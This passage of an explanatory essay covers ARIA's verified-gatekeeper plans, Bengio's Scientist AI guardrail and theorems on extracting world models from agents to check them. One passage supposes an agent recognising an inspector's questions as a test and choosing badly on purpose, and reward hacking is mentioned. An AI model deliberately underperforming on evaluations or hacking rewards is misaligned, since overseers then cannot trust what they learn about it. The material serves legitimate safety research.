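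The change in ambition is clearest in the plans for the electricity grid. The original plan was for a verified AI system to help balance the grid. By November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that grids and water systems now rely on.

### Did AI overtake the plan or make it cheaper?

On one reading, AI advanced too quickly for ARIA's plan to model the world first. ARIA expected to have time to train specialised modelling systems, build gatekeepers with them and show that they worked before general AI became too capable. General AI improved faster than that, and ARIA gave up both the training effort and the next round of physical applications. The new thesis opens with the problem that AI agents can write software far faster than people can verify it, a gap like the one Richens and colleagues worry about.

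The programme takes a different view of the change. If general AI models will soon be good at writing models and proofs anyway, £18 million spent on teaching them is wasted, and better tools will greatly increase what they can do. Software provides decent evidence for this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that verifying seL4, a 9,300-line operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks, ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, and today's models probably do better.

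Software is a favourable case, though, because much of what a modeller needs to know is already in the code and the hardware design. With a wind farm, a capable AI modeller might read both equipment manuals and notice the shared electronics, but if nobody has recorded how those electronics respond to a voltage dip, someone has to measure it. So the programme's interpretation is convincing for the labour of writing models and proofs, but much less so for missing facts about the world.

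It also leaves people with a harder checking job. A proof checker can catch a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI model, but not a world model that leaves out a voltage dip. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme now works on ways for a small team to audit them. If AI agents write world models faster than people can review them, ARIA will only have moved the bottleneck to human review.

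Neither reading shows that trial-and-error agents are ahead on the grid. The general models that surprised ARIA advanced mainly in software and research tasks. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate small electricity users and suppliers with reinforcement learning, and reports that the lack of safety guarantees prevents industry from adopting such agents. Their adoption therefore depends on safety assurance as well as capability.

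ARIA's second reason for the new thesis was that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers, which the original plan depended on, had become less likely. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers could rationally agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees, provided the necessary research took under 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple estimated the prevailing view in 2024 at 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful demonstration would move it to 13 years and 6%. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects its own users but doesn't stop anyone else from deploying an agent without one. Ammann therefore turned to making society more resilient, which secure software helps with even if only some countries and companies adopt it.

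### Can anyone model the open world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs suit systems whose rules people can write out in full, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Even with all the rules, collecting accurate enough data would be very hard. Nobody has proved that today's drones can't crash or that DNA synthesisers can't make smallpox. One supporter of provable safety replied that they agreed with most of the specific points, but expected AI's growing mathematical ability, and the more powerful adversaries that come with it, to change both what is possible and what is necessary.

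*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the related complaint that the framework just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The wind farms are an example of this. But moving the problem has some value, because an engineer can read "the two failures are independent" in a written model and object to it, whereas the same assumption inside a trained controller would be very hard to find.

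In the online comments on the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a critic argued that the world model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks. To approve a program, for example, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered vulnerability. A defender replied that the model only needs to predict the variables in the safety specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and a proof that an AI system never sends data outside a trusted channel might need only a modest model. The critic answered that anything in the world might affect the variables that matter, and asked for interesting cases that existing engineering tools can't handle. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a new drug is harmful, but nobody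 has one yet.

Much of this disagreement depends on what people want to guarantee. "Never send data outside this channel" is a manageable specification, unlike "never give harmful advice". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself says that the second would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many different facts about the world. The framework therefore has little to offer yet for the chatbots that OpenAI and Meta had to correct.

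Supporters have three main ways to make do with an imperfect model. They can bound behaviour without predicting it exactly, watch for signs that the model is wrong, or stay in domains that people understand well.

Bounding works in the wind-farm case. If the modeller assumes nothing about how the two failures are related, then at worst both farms always disconnect together. The blackout risk could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the gatekeeper refuses the request and the gas plant stays on. This keeps the grid safe but saves no fuel. If the bounds are so loose that the gatekeeper refuses nearly everything, nobody will use the system. The critic thought this would happen with code, where a cautious model that couldn't recognise vulnerabilities would have to block every program. Bounds are most useful where a safe alternative has few drawbacks.

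Run-time monitoring covers some of what the bounds leave out. The operator compares sensor readings with the model and switches to the backup policy when they disagree. If small voltage dips made both wind farms falter together, a monitor could detect the connection before a large dip. It would not help if the first sign was both farms disconnecting. The backup also has to be safe under weaker assumptions than the main policy. Switching the system off isn't always a safe backup, for example when a self-driving car is on the motorway.

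Restricting the work to narrow domains is the most dependable option, but it gives up the most. Dalrymple's 2024 criteria favoured problems that scientists already understand in principle, that aren't highly sensitive to starting conditions, and that are hard mainly because they have many interacting parts. The 2026 call on cybersecurity is narrower. It covers attacks that send data to a system to make its code misbehave, and leaves out phishing, misconfiguration and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that the covered attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even for these attacks, it warns that a specification may be incomplete and that real attacks may fall outside the assumptions. It plans to have an independent team spend one week of every eight trying to break what the other teams have proved secure.

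*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more boldly that if AI can become dangerous enough to cause the worst scenarios, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. Many of those scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. At most, this shows that such a model could exist inside an AI system. The model could be as unreadable as the predictor that guards the diamond in the vault, in which case people would still have nothing to audit.

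### Scientist AI

A team led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to train a usable world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's design, called Scientist AI. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The system is *non-agentic*, meaning it explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. As a guardrail for an agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

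Scientist AI is supposed to keep several theories in play and weight each by how well the data support it. For a proposed action $a$ and data $D$, the estimate is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_{T}P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

where $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose the grid's records leave an 80% probability that the wind farms fail independently and 20% that a shared fault can disconnect both. Switching off the gas plant then carries a risk of 0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.2 × 0.0001, or about 2 in 100,000. That is twice the limit, so the guardrail blocks the action. A gatekeeper that held only the more probable theory would have approved it.

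The protection covers only theories the system has thought of. If none of them includes the shared electronics, the estimate goes back to one in a million. The critic in the online exchange also doubted that weighting theories this way would work much better than training several ordinary networks and comparing their answers. The defender pointed out that ordinary networks are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations and that combining a few of them hasn't helped much. But the defender agreed that the advantages of weighting theories were speculative until there was a concrete algorithm to study.

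*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places the approach at Level 2 for world models, above a black-box simulator and below a model that experts have fully audited. People could test whether it gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. That wouldn't satisfy Worden, who accepts only written models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* is less absolute, but still describes it as an open engineering challenge to turn a network's learned dynamics into verifiable predictions.

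Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the two main design choices. The first is to train the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting what people believe. This is meant to avoid the weakness of the vault's reporter, which might learn to repeat whatever a person watching the footage would think. The second is never to reward the predictor during training for the effects of its answers on the world, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

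Under stated assumptions, the paper derives a bound showing that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The reasoning is that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and training penalises the miscalibrated probabilities this would involve. The result covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The safety case would therefore not cover a predictor that honestly overlooked the wind farms' shared electronics, even though that mistake would still lead to the blackout.

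LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described Scientist AI as under development, so it has no track record yet of catching an agent's bad decisions in a real environment.

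## A 2025 theorem: a capable general agent already contains a world model

ARIA and LawZero both aim to build a world model separate from the agents it is meant to check. Richens and colleagues point to the agent itself as another source. They prove that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals in an environment must contain an accurate model of that environment, however its developers trained it. They also give a procedure for working out the model from the agent's choices.

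One objection is that a robot can act well while knowing very little. With the four-minute detour, for example, a robot that pushes shows only that its policy suits some chance above 0.25.

But the robot's choices on other errands reveal more. Suppose a carpenter planes the door, so that a push now opens it 70% of the time and getting through takes 1.43 minutes on average. A good robot will push if the detour takes 1.5 minutes and go round if it takes 1.4. Pushing is right in the first case only if the chance of the door opening is above 66.7%, and going round is right in the second only if it is below 71.4%. We can therefore infer that the chance is between those two numbers, although the robot never reported it. The proof uses the same idea, with goals in place of detours.

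### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem covers a simple kind of environment, a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

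In the corridor, this means the door closes again after the robot goes through, and no accident is permanent. The state has to include the weather, or the door's behaviour would change from day to day, and the robot needs a sensor for damp. Real buildings don't meet all of these conditions, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent that can't see everything would have to learn.

A goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time for reaching them, which can be now, the next step or any later time. Goals can be chained, as in "fetch the parcel, then get to the door, then push", or combined as alternatives with "or". The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the chain, or in the longest chain if there are several. One example in the paper is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair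 is difficult, looking for an engineer is the better option, but if engineers are hard to find, attempting the repair may be better. The robot's choice therefore gives information about how hard the repair is and how hard engineers are to find.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one definite action. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth *n* or less,

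$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\times\,\Pr(\text{best possible agent achieves it})$$

If the best possible robot would achieve a goal half the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 45% of the time. The robot may still fail often at goals that are hard even for the best possible robot. The definition assumes nothing about how the agent works inside and doesn't require its preferences to be rational.

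Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to depth *n*, but their proof only requires the agent to be good at a small family of simple either-or goals. They suggest this could help explain how abilities emerge in AI systems without specific training. An agent that masters a few simple tasks may already contain enough information to plan for many others, though the theorem doesn't show that the agent can use it.

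### Finding the door's probability from the robot's choices

Suppose an inspector wants to know how often a push opens the door. The inspector can give the robot goals but can't look inside it. One of these goals concerns five pushes and offers two ways to succeed:

- Begin with a push, and then have the door open at most *k* times in five tries.
- Begin by stepping back, and then have the door open more than *k* times in five tries.

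The robot's opening move only commits it to one of the options, so the inspector can tell from that move which option the robot has picked. The move doesn't count as one of the five tries.

The robot can take as long as it likes to return to the door between tries. Because it can always get back eventually, the journey doesn't affect its chances. Success depends only on *X*, the number of pushes that open the door. If each push works with probability *P*, the chance of exactly *r* openings in *N* tries is

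$$\Pr(X=r)=\frac{N!}{r!\,(N-r)!}\,P^{r}(1-P)^{N-r}$$

For the planed door, with *P* = 0.7 and *N* = 5, the chances are:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than *k* |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | More than *k* |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than *k* |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | At most *k* |

The inspector raises *k* one step at a time. The best possible robot steps back for every *k* up to 3 and pushes when *k* reaches 4. The algorithm takes the value at which the robot switches, written *k*\*, subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries. Here that gives (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

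The exact match is luck, because with five tries the algorithm can return only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The best possible robot would switch at 4 for any chance between about 0.69 and 0.87. More tries give a finer scale. With 50 tries the robot switches at 35 and the estimate is 0.69, and with 500 it switches at 350 and the estimate is 0.699.

Each try adds two sub-goals to the chain, one for returning to the door and pushing it, and one for the result. The opening move adds one more, so five tries make a goal of depth 11, 50 tries a goal of depth 101, and 500 tries a goal of depth 1,001.

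The robot never has to carry out these goals, because the inspector needs only its first action. A question about 500 pushes therefore takes no longer than one about five. By halving the range of *k* with each question, the inspector can find the switch among 500 values in about nine questions. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

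### How far off the estimate can be

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may pick the less likely option if that option is at least 90% as likely as the other. It may therefore switch a little too early or too late, but the proof limits the size of this error.

At the switch, the robot picked "at most *k*\*". One step earlier it picked "more than *k*\* − 1", which means "*k*\* or more". Its failure rate allowed each choice only if the chosen option was at least 1 − δ times as likely as the alternative. With a little algebra, this gives

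$$\Pr(X\le k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(X\ge k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

If δ is 0, both probabilities are at least one half, so *k*\* is the median number of openings. If δ is 0.1, they are at least 0.47, so *k*\* is still near the middle. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its average, implies that *k*\* is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average.

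For 50 pushes, the average is 35 openings and the standard deviation is 3.24. With a δ of 0.1, the robot has to switch within about 3.4 of 35. Dividing by 50 gives a largest possible error of about 0.07. Written in terms of goal depth, with $\hat P$ for the estimate, this is Theorem 1:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the planed door, the bound works out as follows:

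| Goal depth *n* | Pushes | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column describes a poor robot, which may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one. At depth 1,001, we can still work out the door's probability of opening from the robot's choices to within 0.06. Over 500 pushes, the door will almost certainly open close to 350 times, so an option such as "at most 300" has almost no chance of succeeding. A robot that picked it would fail to meet even this low standard.

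The inspector learns about as much from the better robot's choices as from testing the door directly. Someone who pushes the door 50 times and counts the openings will typically be off by about 0.065, while the questions about 50 pushes give an answer that is off by at most 0.07. For agents with a low failure rate and a large goal depth, the paper derives a tighter result, in which the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term proportional to $1/n$.

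Theorem 1 requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated the transition probabilities at random and limited each action to at most five outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long. For each length, they trained ten agents, each on a different record.

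They used a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof, which uses streaks and has weaker error bounds. For the planed door, the inspector might offer the robot a choice between ten openings in a row and *k* failures in a row. Ten openings in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures 9% and three failures 2.7%, so the best possible robot switches to the openings when *k* reaches 3. The algorithm again subtracts a half, here from 3, and solves $P^{10}=(1-P)^{2.5}$, which gives an estimate of 0.72.

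These were the average errors in the recovered probabilities, for some of the training lengths and goal depths tested:

| Steps of training data | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and their choices gave more accurate models. For each agent, the team estimated the greatest depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 4%. The models' average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as the theorem's worst-case bound.

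Deeper questions reduced the errors up to a depth of about 100, after which the errors hardly changed. This suggests that the remaining error came from what the agents had learned, not from the questioning. A 10,000-step record contains about 100 visits to each combination of state and action. Estimating the probability of a one-in-five outcome by counting how often it occurs in 100 visits typically leaves an error of about 0.03, close to the algorithm's error for the best-trained agents.

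Every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The method still worked, and the streak questions help explain why. A small error in an agent's knowledge can cause a very high failure rate on an extreme goal. Suppose a door opens half the time and a robot acts as if the chance were 0.52. The robot will choose 100 openings in a row over 90 failures to open in a row, even though the second streak is about a thousand times as likely. Its failure rate on that goal is 99.9%, yet the point at which it switches between the two choices still gives the door's probability of opening to within about 0.02.

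The experiment is weaker evidence about model-free agents because its agents were model-based. Each one learned an explicit transition table and planned with it, and the algorithm saw only the resulting choices. The results show that questioning an agent can recover a model from its behaviour, but only the theorem supports the claim that a model-free agent would have a model to recover.

### The good regulator theorem and causal models

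The idea that control requires a model has a long history. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone designing a successful regulator has to build a model, which earlier writers had treated as optional. In their setup, a regulator's goal is to keep outcomes as uniform as possible. They showed that in any given state of the system, every action a perfect regulator might take must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise it could make outcomes more uniform by always choosing one of those actions. The simplest perfect regulator therefore takes a fixed action in each state, and they called this rule a model of the system.

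This is a very weak sense of "model". By this definition, if the best way to keep a corridor quiet is to stand still, a robot that stands still in every state has a model of the building. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading Wentworth had seen on any maths paper, and offers a repair. If a regulator has to store information before it learns which of many games it will play, and it keeps no more than it needs, then what it stores must be equivalent to the best available estimate of the system's state. As in the 2025 theorem, the variety of tasks makes a model necessary.

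Another repair of the good regulator theorem does not require an agent to succeed at a variety of tasks. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies part of the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so success at a single task does not guarantee a model that would help a safety inspector.

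Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a stronger result for agents that adapt to changes in their environment. The agent learns what has changed and must choose well without retraining, like a doctor moving to a ward where every patient has received a new drug. If it chooses well across a large enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which describes what would happen if someone intervened on any of the relevant variables. For small shortfalls in performance, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

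Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with two treatments and a hidden condition that determines which one works. An experimenter sets how common the condition is and tells the agent. As the condition becomes more common, the agent eventually switches treatments, and the point at which it switches reveals the treatment effectiveness implied by its policy. The switch plays the same role as *k*\* does for the door.

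The 2024 proof covers single decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis, while the 2025 theorem covers sequences of actions that do. Adapting to new environments, the subject of the 2024 proof, also takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, the subject of the 2025 theorem. Suppose a lamp above a door is red whenever the door is locked. A transition table records that the two go together, which is enough for a robot that receives new goals in the same building. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp controlled the lock or the reverse.

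### What nobody can learn also limits agents

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that training a sufficiently general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder, because anyone who has such an agent can obtain the model by querying it.

Suppose the only information about a new door is a record of 50 pushes. That isn't enough to tell reliably whether the door opens 70% or 75% of the time. But from a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 1,001, we could work out the probability to within 0.02. So no training method, model-free or otherwise, can guarantee such a robot from those 50 pushes, though one might produce it by chance.

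The obstacles that keep people from modelling real environments therefore limit general agents too, which undercuts the safety argument at its weakest step. Where nobody can learn the dynamics in advance, an agent has to keep learning while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds. If each push takes a minute, 500 pushes take more than eight hours. The team's conference poster, *General agents need world models*, gives the limit as "Capability ≤ ability to understand the world and simulate it."

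The paper also concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that if model-free training produces a general agent, that agent contains a world model. It contains one in the sense that its policy determines one, much as the Q-learning robot's value of 8 determined the door's probability. The theorem doesn't show that model-free training fails, and developers who train this way still avoid having to write a model down. The theorem also doesn't address whether they need more data or computing power than developers who start with a model.

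### Extracting the model for safety

The paper also concludes that people could extract the agent's world model and use it to check what the agent will do. Suppose the inspector's questions show that pushing the door at full speed knocks over a trolley parked behind it 30% of the time. The inspector could test that figure with an empty trolley, work out how often the robot's usual route would cause an accident, and forbid full-speed pushes.

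The algorithm from the proof needs only the agent's policy, and it is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks usually need access to the network's internal calculations, and they may have to start again when the network or its environment changes. A hospital could in principle use the algorithm on a robot whose manufacturer keeps the network secret, as long as the robot accepts goals of the required kind.

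The extracted model also becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, especially at long chains of sub-goals. This is encouraging because Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking to matter most in long-term planning. In reward hacking, an agent earns its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Richens and Everitt had similarly argued from their causal theorem that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller.

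Unlike training a reporter for the diamond vault, this approach relies on the robot's choices rather than its statements. A reporter can give false answers and still pass its training. A robot whose choices misrepresent the door fails more of its goals, so its competence limits how misleading those choices can be. This limit holds only if the robot pursues the inspector's goals as competently as it pursues others. If it recognised the inspector's goals as a test and chose badly on purpose, it would fail more of them, and the limit would no longer protect the inspector.

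The inspector may also want to know what the robot gets wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm can help with this if we instead assume that the robot already has a world model and acts nearly as well as possible according to it, whether or not the model is right. The same questions then recover that model. If it wrongly predicts that ramming the door is harmless, the inspector could find the mistake before the robot acts on it.

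### What the theorem changes about the claim

Under the theorem's assumptions, a general agent can't outpace every model of its environment, because its own implicit model has to improve as it does. But people may know much less than the agent. A robot trained on a million door pushes could have accurate information that the staff lack about every door in a hospital.

The theorem gives people a way to close this gap, but it doesn't show that they can do so in practice. At nine questions per entry, the 5-million-entry table for 1,000 states and 5 actions would take 45 million questions, which may be feasible for software. But twenty doors have about a million combined states, so with the same 5 actions the table would have more than five trillion entries. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work.

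Even a complete extraction might leave people with a model they can't use. An inspector can check a single entry by pushing the door, but nobody can read five trillion entries, so in practice the inspector would query the table much like a learned simulator. The model also depends on someone's choice of variables, a problem that Levine raises. The inspector can ask about the trolley only if the goals can refer to a trolley. If the robot's behaviour depends on a feature of the corridor that people have no name for, the questions may never cover it.

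The order is also the reverse of ARIA's original plan, because the agent has to become capable before anyone can extract a world model from it. An inspector could still question a robot after training and before the hospital puts it to work, since the questions don't require the robot to actually push anything. But the extracted model comes too late to prevent accidents during training, so a team that trains a robot by trial and error in a real building has to accept that risk.

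## Where the theorem stops: narrow agents, rare events and estimates nobody can check

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that pursue long chains of sub-goals with a limited failure rate. If an agent fails to meet either condition, an inspector may learn much less from its choices.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a *myopic* agent, whose goals cover only the next step, can't be used to bound any single transition probability, even if those choices are perfect.

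Suppose the inspector gives a myopic robot the goal "have the door open on the next step", and the robot pushes instead of stepping back. It would push whether pushing works 1% or 99% of the time, as long as stepping back works less often. The inspector can therefore infer which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, so whatever the robot chooses is consistent with such an environment, and the door's chance of opening could be anything from 0 to 1.

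The proof relies on ties between actions, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. If a lottery picked the next state 99% of the time, whatever the robot did, and the robot's action had its normal effect the other 1%, the best choice for every immediate goal would stay the same. But the door's chance of opening could be almost anything, depending on the lottery.

An inspector who already knows one probability can use it to bound another. If a button opens the door 60% of the time and a perfect myopic robot pushes the door instead, pushing must work at least 60% of the time. Longer goals remove the need for a known probability, because the robot has to compare different numbers of openings of the same door.

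A recommender trained only to get the next click has nearly myopic goals. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that its choices contain a model of how it changes its users, which is the model an auditor would want.

### Agents trained for one reward

Many agents plan ahead but pursue only one objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much the best policy for a single reward reveals. They start from complete ignorance, with every possible transition function equally likely, and ask how far someone can narrow the possibilities by learning which policy earns the most reward. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the answer is exactly

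$$|S|\,\log_2|A|\ \text{bits}$$

A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state picks one of $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in an environment changes which policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which policy is best rules out all the environments outside its share. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. It also holds whether the agent maximizes a total over a fixed period, a long-run average, or a sum that gives later rewards less weight.

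With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, as much as the answers to 46 yes-or-no questions. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1, which leaves 19 free. The gap widens in larger environments. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 2,300 bits, while the environment has nearly 5 million free probabilities.

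These figures are based only on the robot's behaviour. An inspector who could also see its internal numbers might learn more, just as the Q-learning robot's value of 8 showed that the door opened half the time. But for an inspector who sees only behaviour, the result brings back much of the original worry about model-free agents. A company could train an excellent parcel robot, and the inspector could learn almost nothing from its policy about what would happen if the robot acted differently.

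### Events too rare for the agent to need

Suppose a full-speed push traps somebody's fingers one time in 1,000. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101, Theorem 1 limits the error in the extracted probability to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.001\times 0.999}{100\times 0.9}}\approx 0.005$$

The possible error is nearly five times the probability itself.

A depth of 101 allows questions about 50 pushes, and 50 pushes will probably injure nobody whether the risk of injury per push is 1 in 1,000 or zero. The robot's choices can be the same in both cases. With a failure rate of 0.1, its choices can stay the same for any risk up to about 1.5%. A robot that pushed doors at full speed 200 times a day could injure about three people a day while the inspector's estimate of the risk was zero.

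Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not need to learn low-probability transitions. The guaranteed error falls only slowly as depth increases. To bring it down to half the true probability, the inspector needs a depth of about 8,900 for a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about 890,000 for a risk of 1 in 100,000, the limit in the wind-farm example. The theorem doesn't cover permanent catastrophes at any depth, such as a fire that destroys the building, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to every state.

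The inspector could avoid part of the problem by asking a different question. If the robot can toss a fair coin, the inspector could offer it a choice between two goals. One succeeds if the next push traps somebody's fingers, and the other succeeds if the coin lands heads ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The robot only has to reveal its first move, so nobody gets hurt. By varying the number of heads, the inspector could estimate the risk to within a factor of about two and a half, using goals with a depth of around 25.

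This works only if the robot's failure rate holds for such goals. If the robot treats trapped fingers as impossible, it will choose twelve heads in a row even though the accident is four times as likely. Its failure rate on that goal is then 76%, though it could still have an excellent record on deliveries.

### Agents that are good at some things

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from this kind of uneven skill. They consider deterministic agents with no memory, which choose an action from the current state and the goal alone. They prove that if such an agent is less than perfect at even one goal, no limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold at every depth.

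The proof repeats a goal that the agent is less likely to achieve than the best possible agent. Suppose a robot is 95% as likely as the best possible robot to complete an errand. If the goal is to complete it 45 times in a row, returning to the start each time, the robot's chance of success is at most $0.95^{45}$, or about 10%, of the best robot's. With more repetitions, this ratio approaches zero.

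This doesn't refute Theorem 1, which requires the failure rate to hold only up to a chosen depth. An agent with memory might also improve as it repeats the errand. But a single failure rate for all goals describes most real agents poorly, so Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time.

Their questions differ slightly from those in the 2025 proof. The robot chooses between having the door open exactly *r* times in *N* tries and having it open exactly *r* + 1 times. The two options are equally likely when the door's chance of opening is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so the value of *r* at which the robot switches places that chance between two neighbouring points on a fine scale. If the robot's failure rate on these questions is δ, which must be below 0.5, then

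$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

To compare this with Theorem 1, we have to convert tries into depth, since *N* tries make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1:

| True chance | Tries | Failure rate | Largest error, Theorem 1 | Largest error, certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
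| 0.7 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The new bound is much tighter for a very competent agent and an ordinary event, but looser for rare events, higher failure rates and very deep goals, because its second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows. Over 500 pushes of the planed door, exactly 350 openings and exactly 351 are almost equally likely, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can switch about ten openings too early or too late, an error of 0.02. More tries don't help, because neighbouring counts become even harder to tell apart.

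Lu and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They leave out the 2025 paper's tighter approximation for low failure rates, in which every part of the error shrinks as depth increases. For the planed door with 500 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, this approximation gives an error of about 0.007, well below both figures in the table.

### A certificate that needs the answer

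The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It computes the range of probabilities that the agent's choices imply and issues a certificate only if the true value lies in that range. Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, logged data or a targeted measurement could supply the value. They also point out that only the certification step uses it, since the estimate comes from the agent's choices.

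Both points are fair, but they change what the method is for. An inspector who already knows that the door opens 70% of the time can use the method to check whether the robot's behavior is consistent with that figure, but won't learn anything new about the door. This helps the inspector decide where the robot may work, but it doesn't help people who have no model of the place.

The experiments suggest that certificates would be scarce. Lu and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then tested 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With 100 tries, 29% of the transitions passed at a failure rate of 0.1, and 7% at 0.01. The certified estimates were far more accurate than the rest. In a maze with 625 states, the team placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently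 fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Like the agents in the 2025 experiment, these were model-based.

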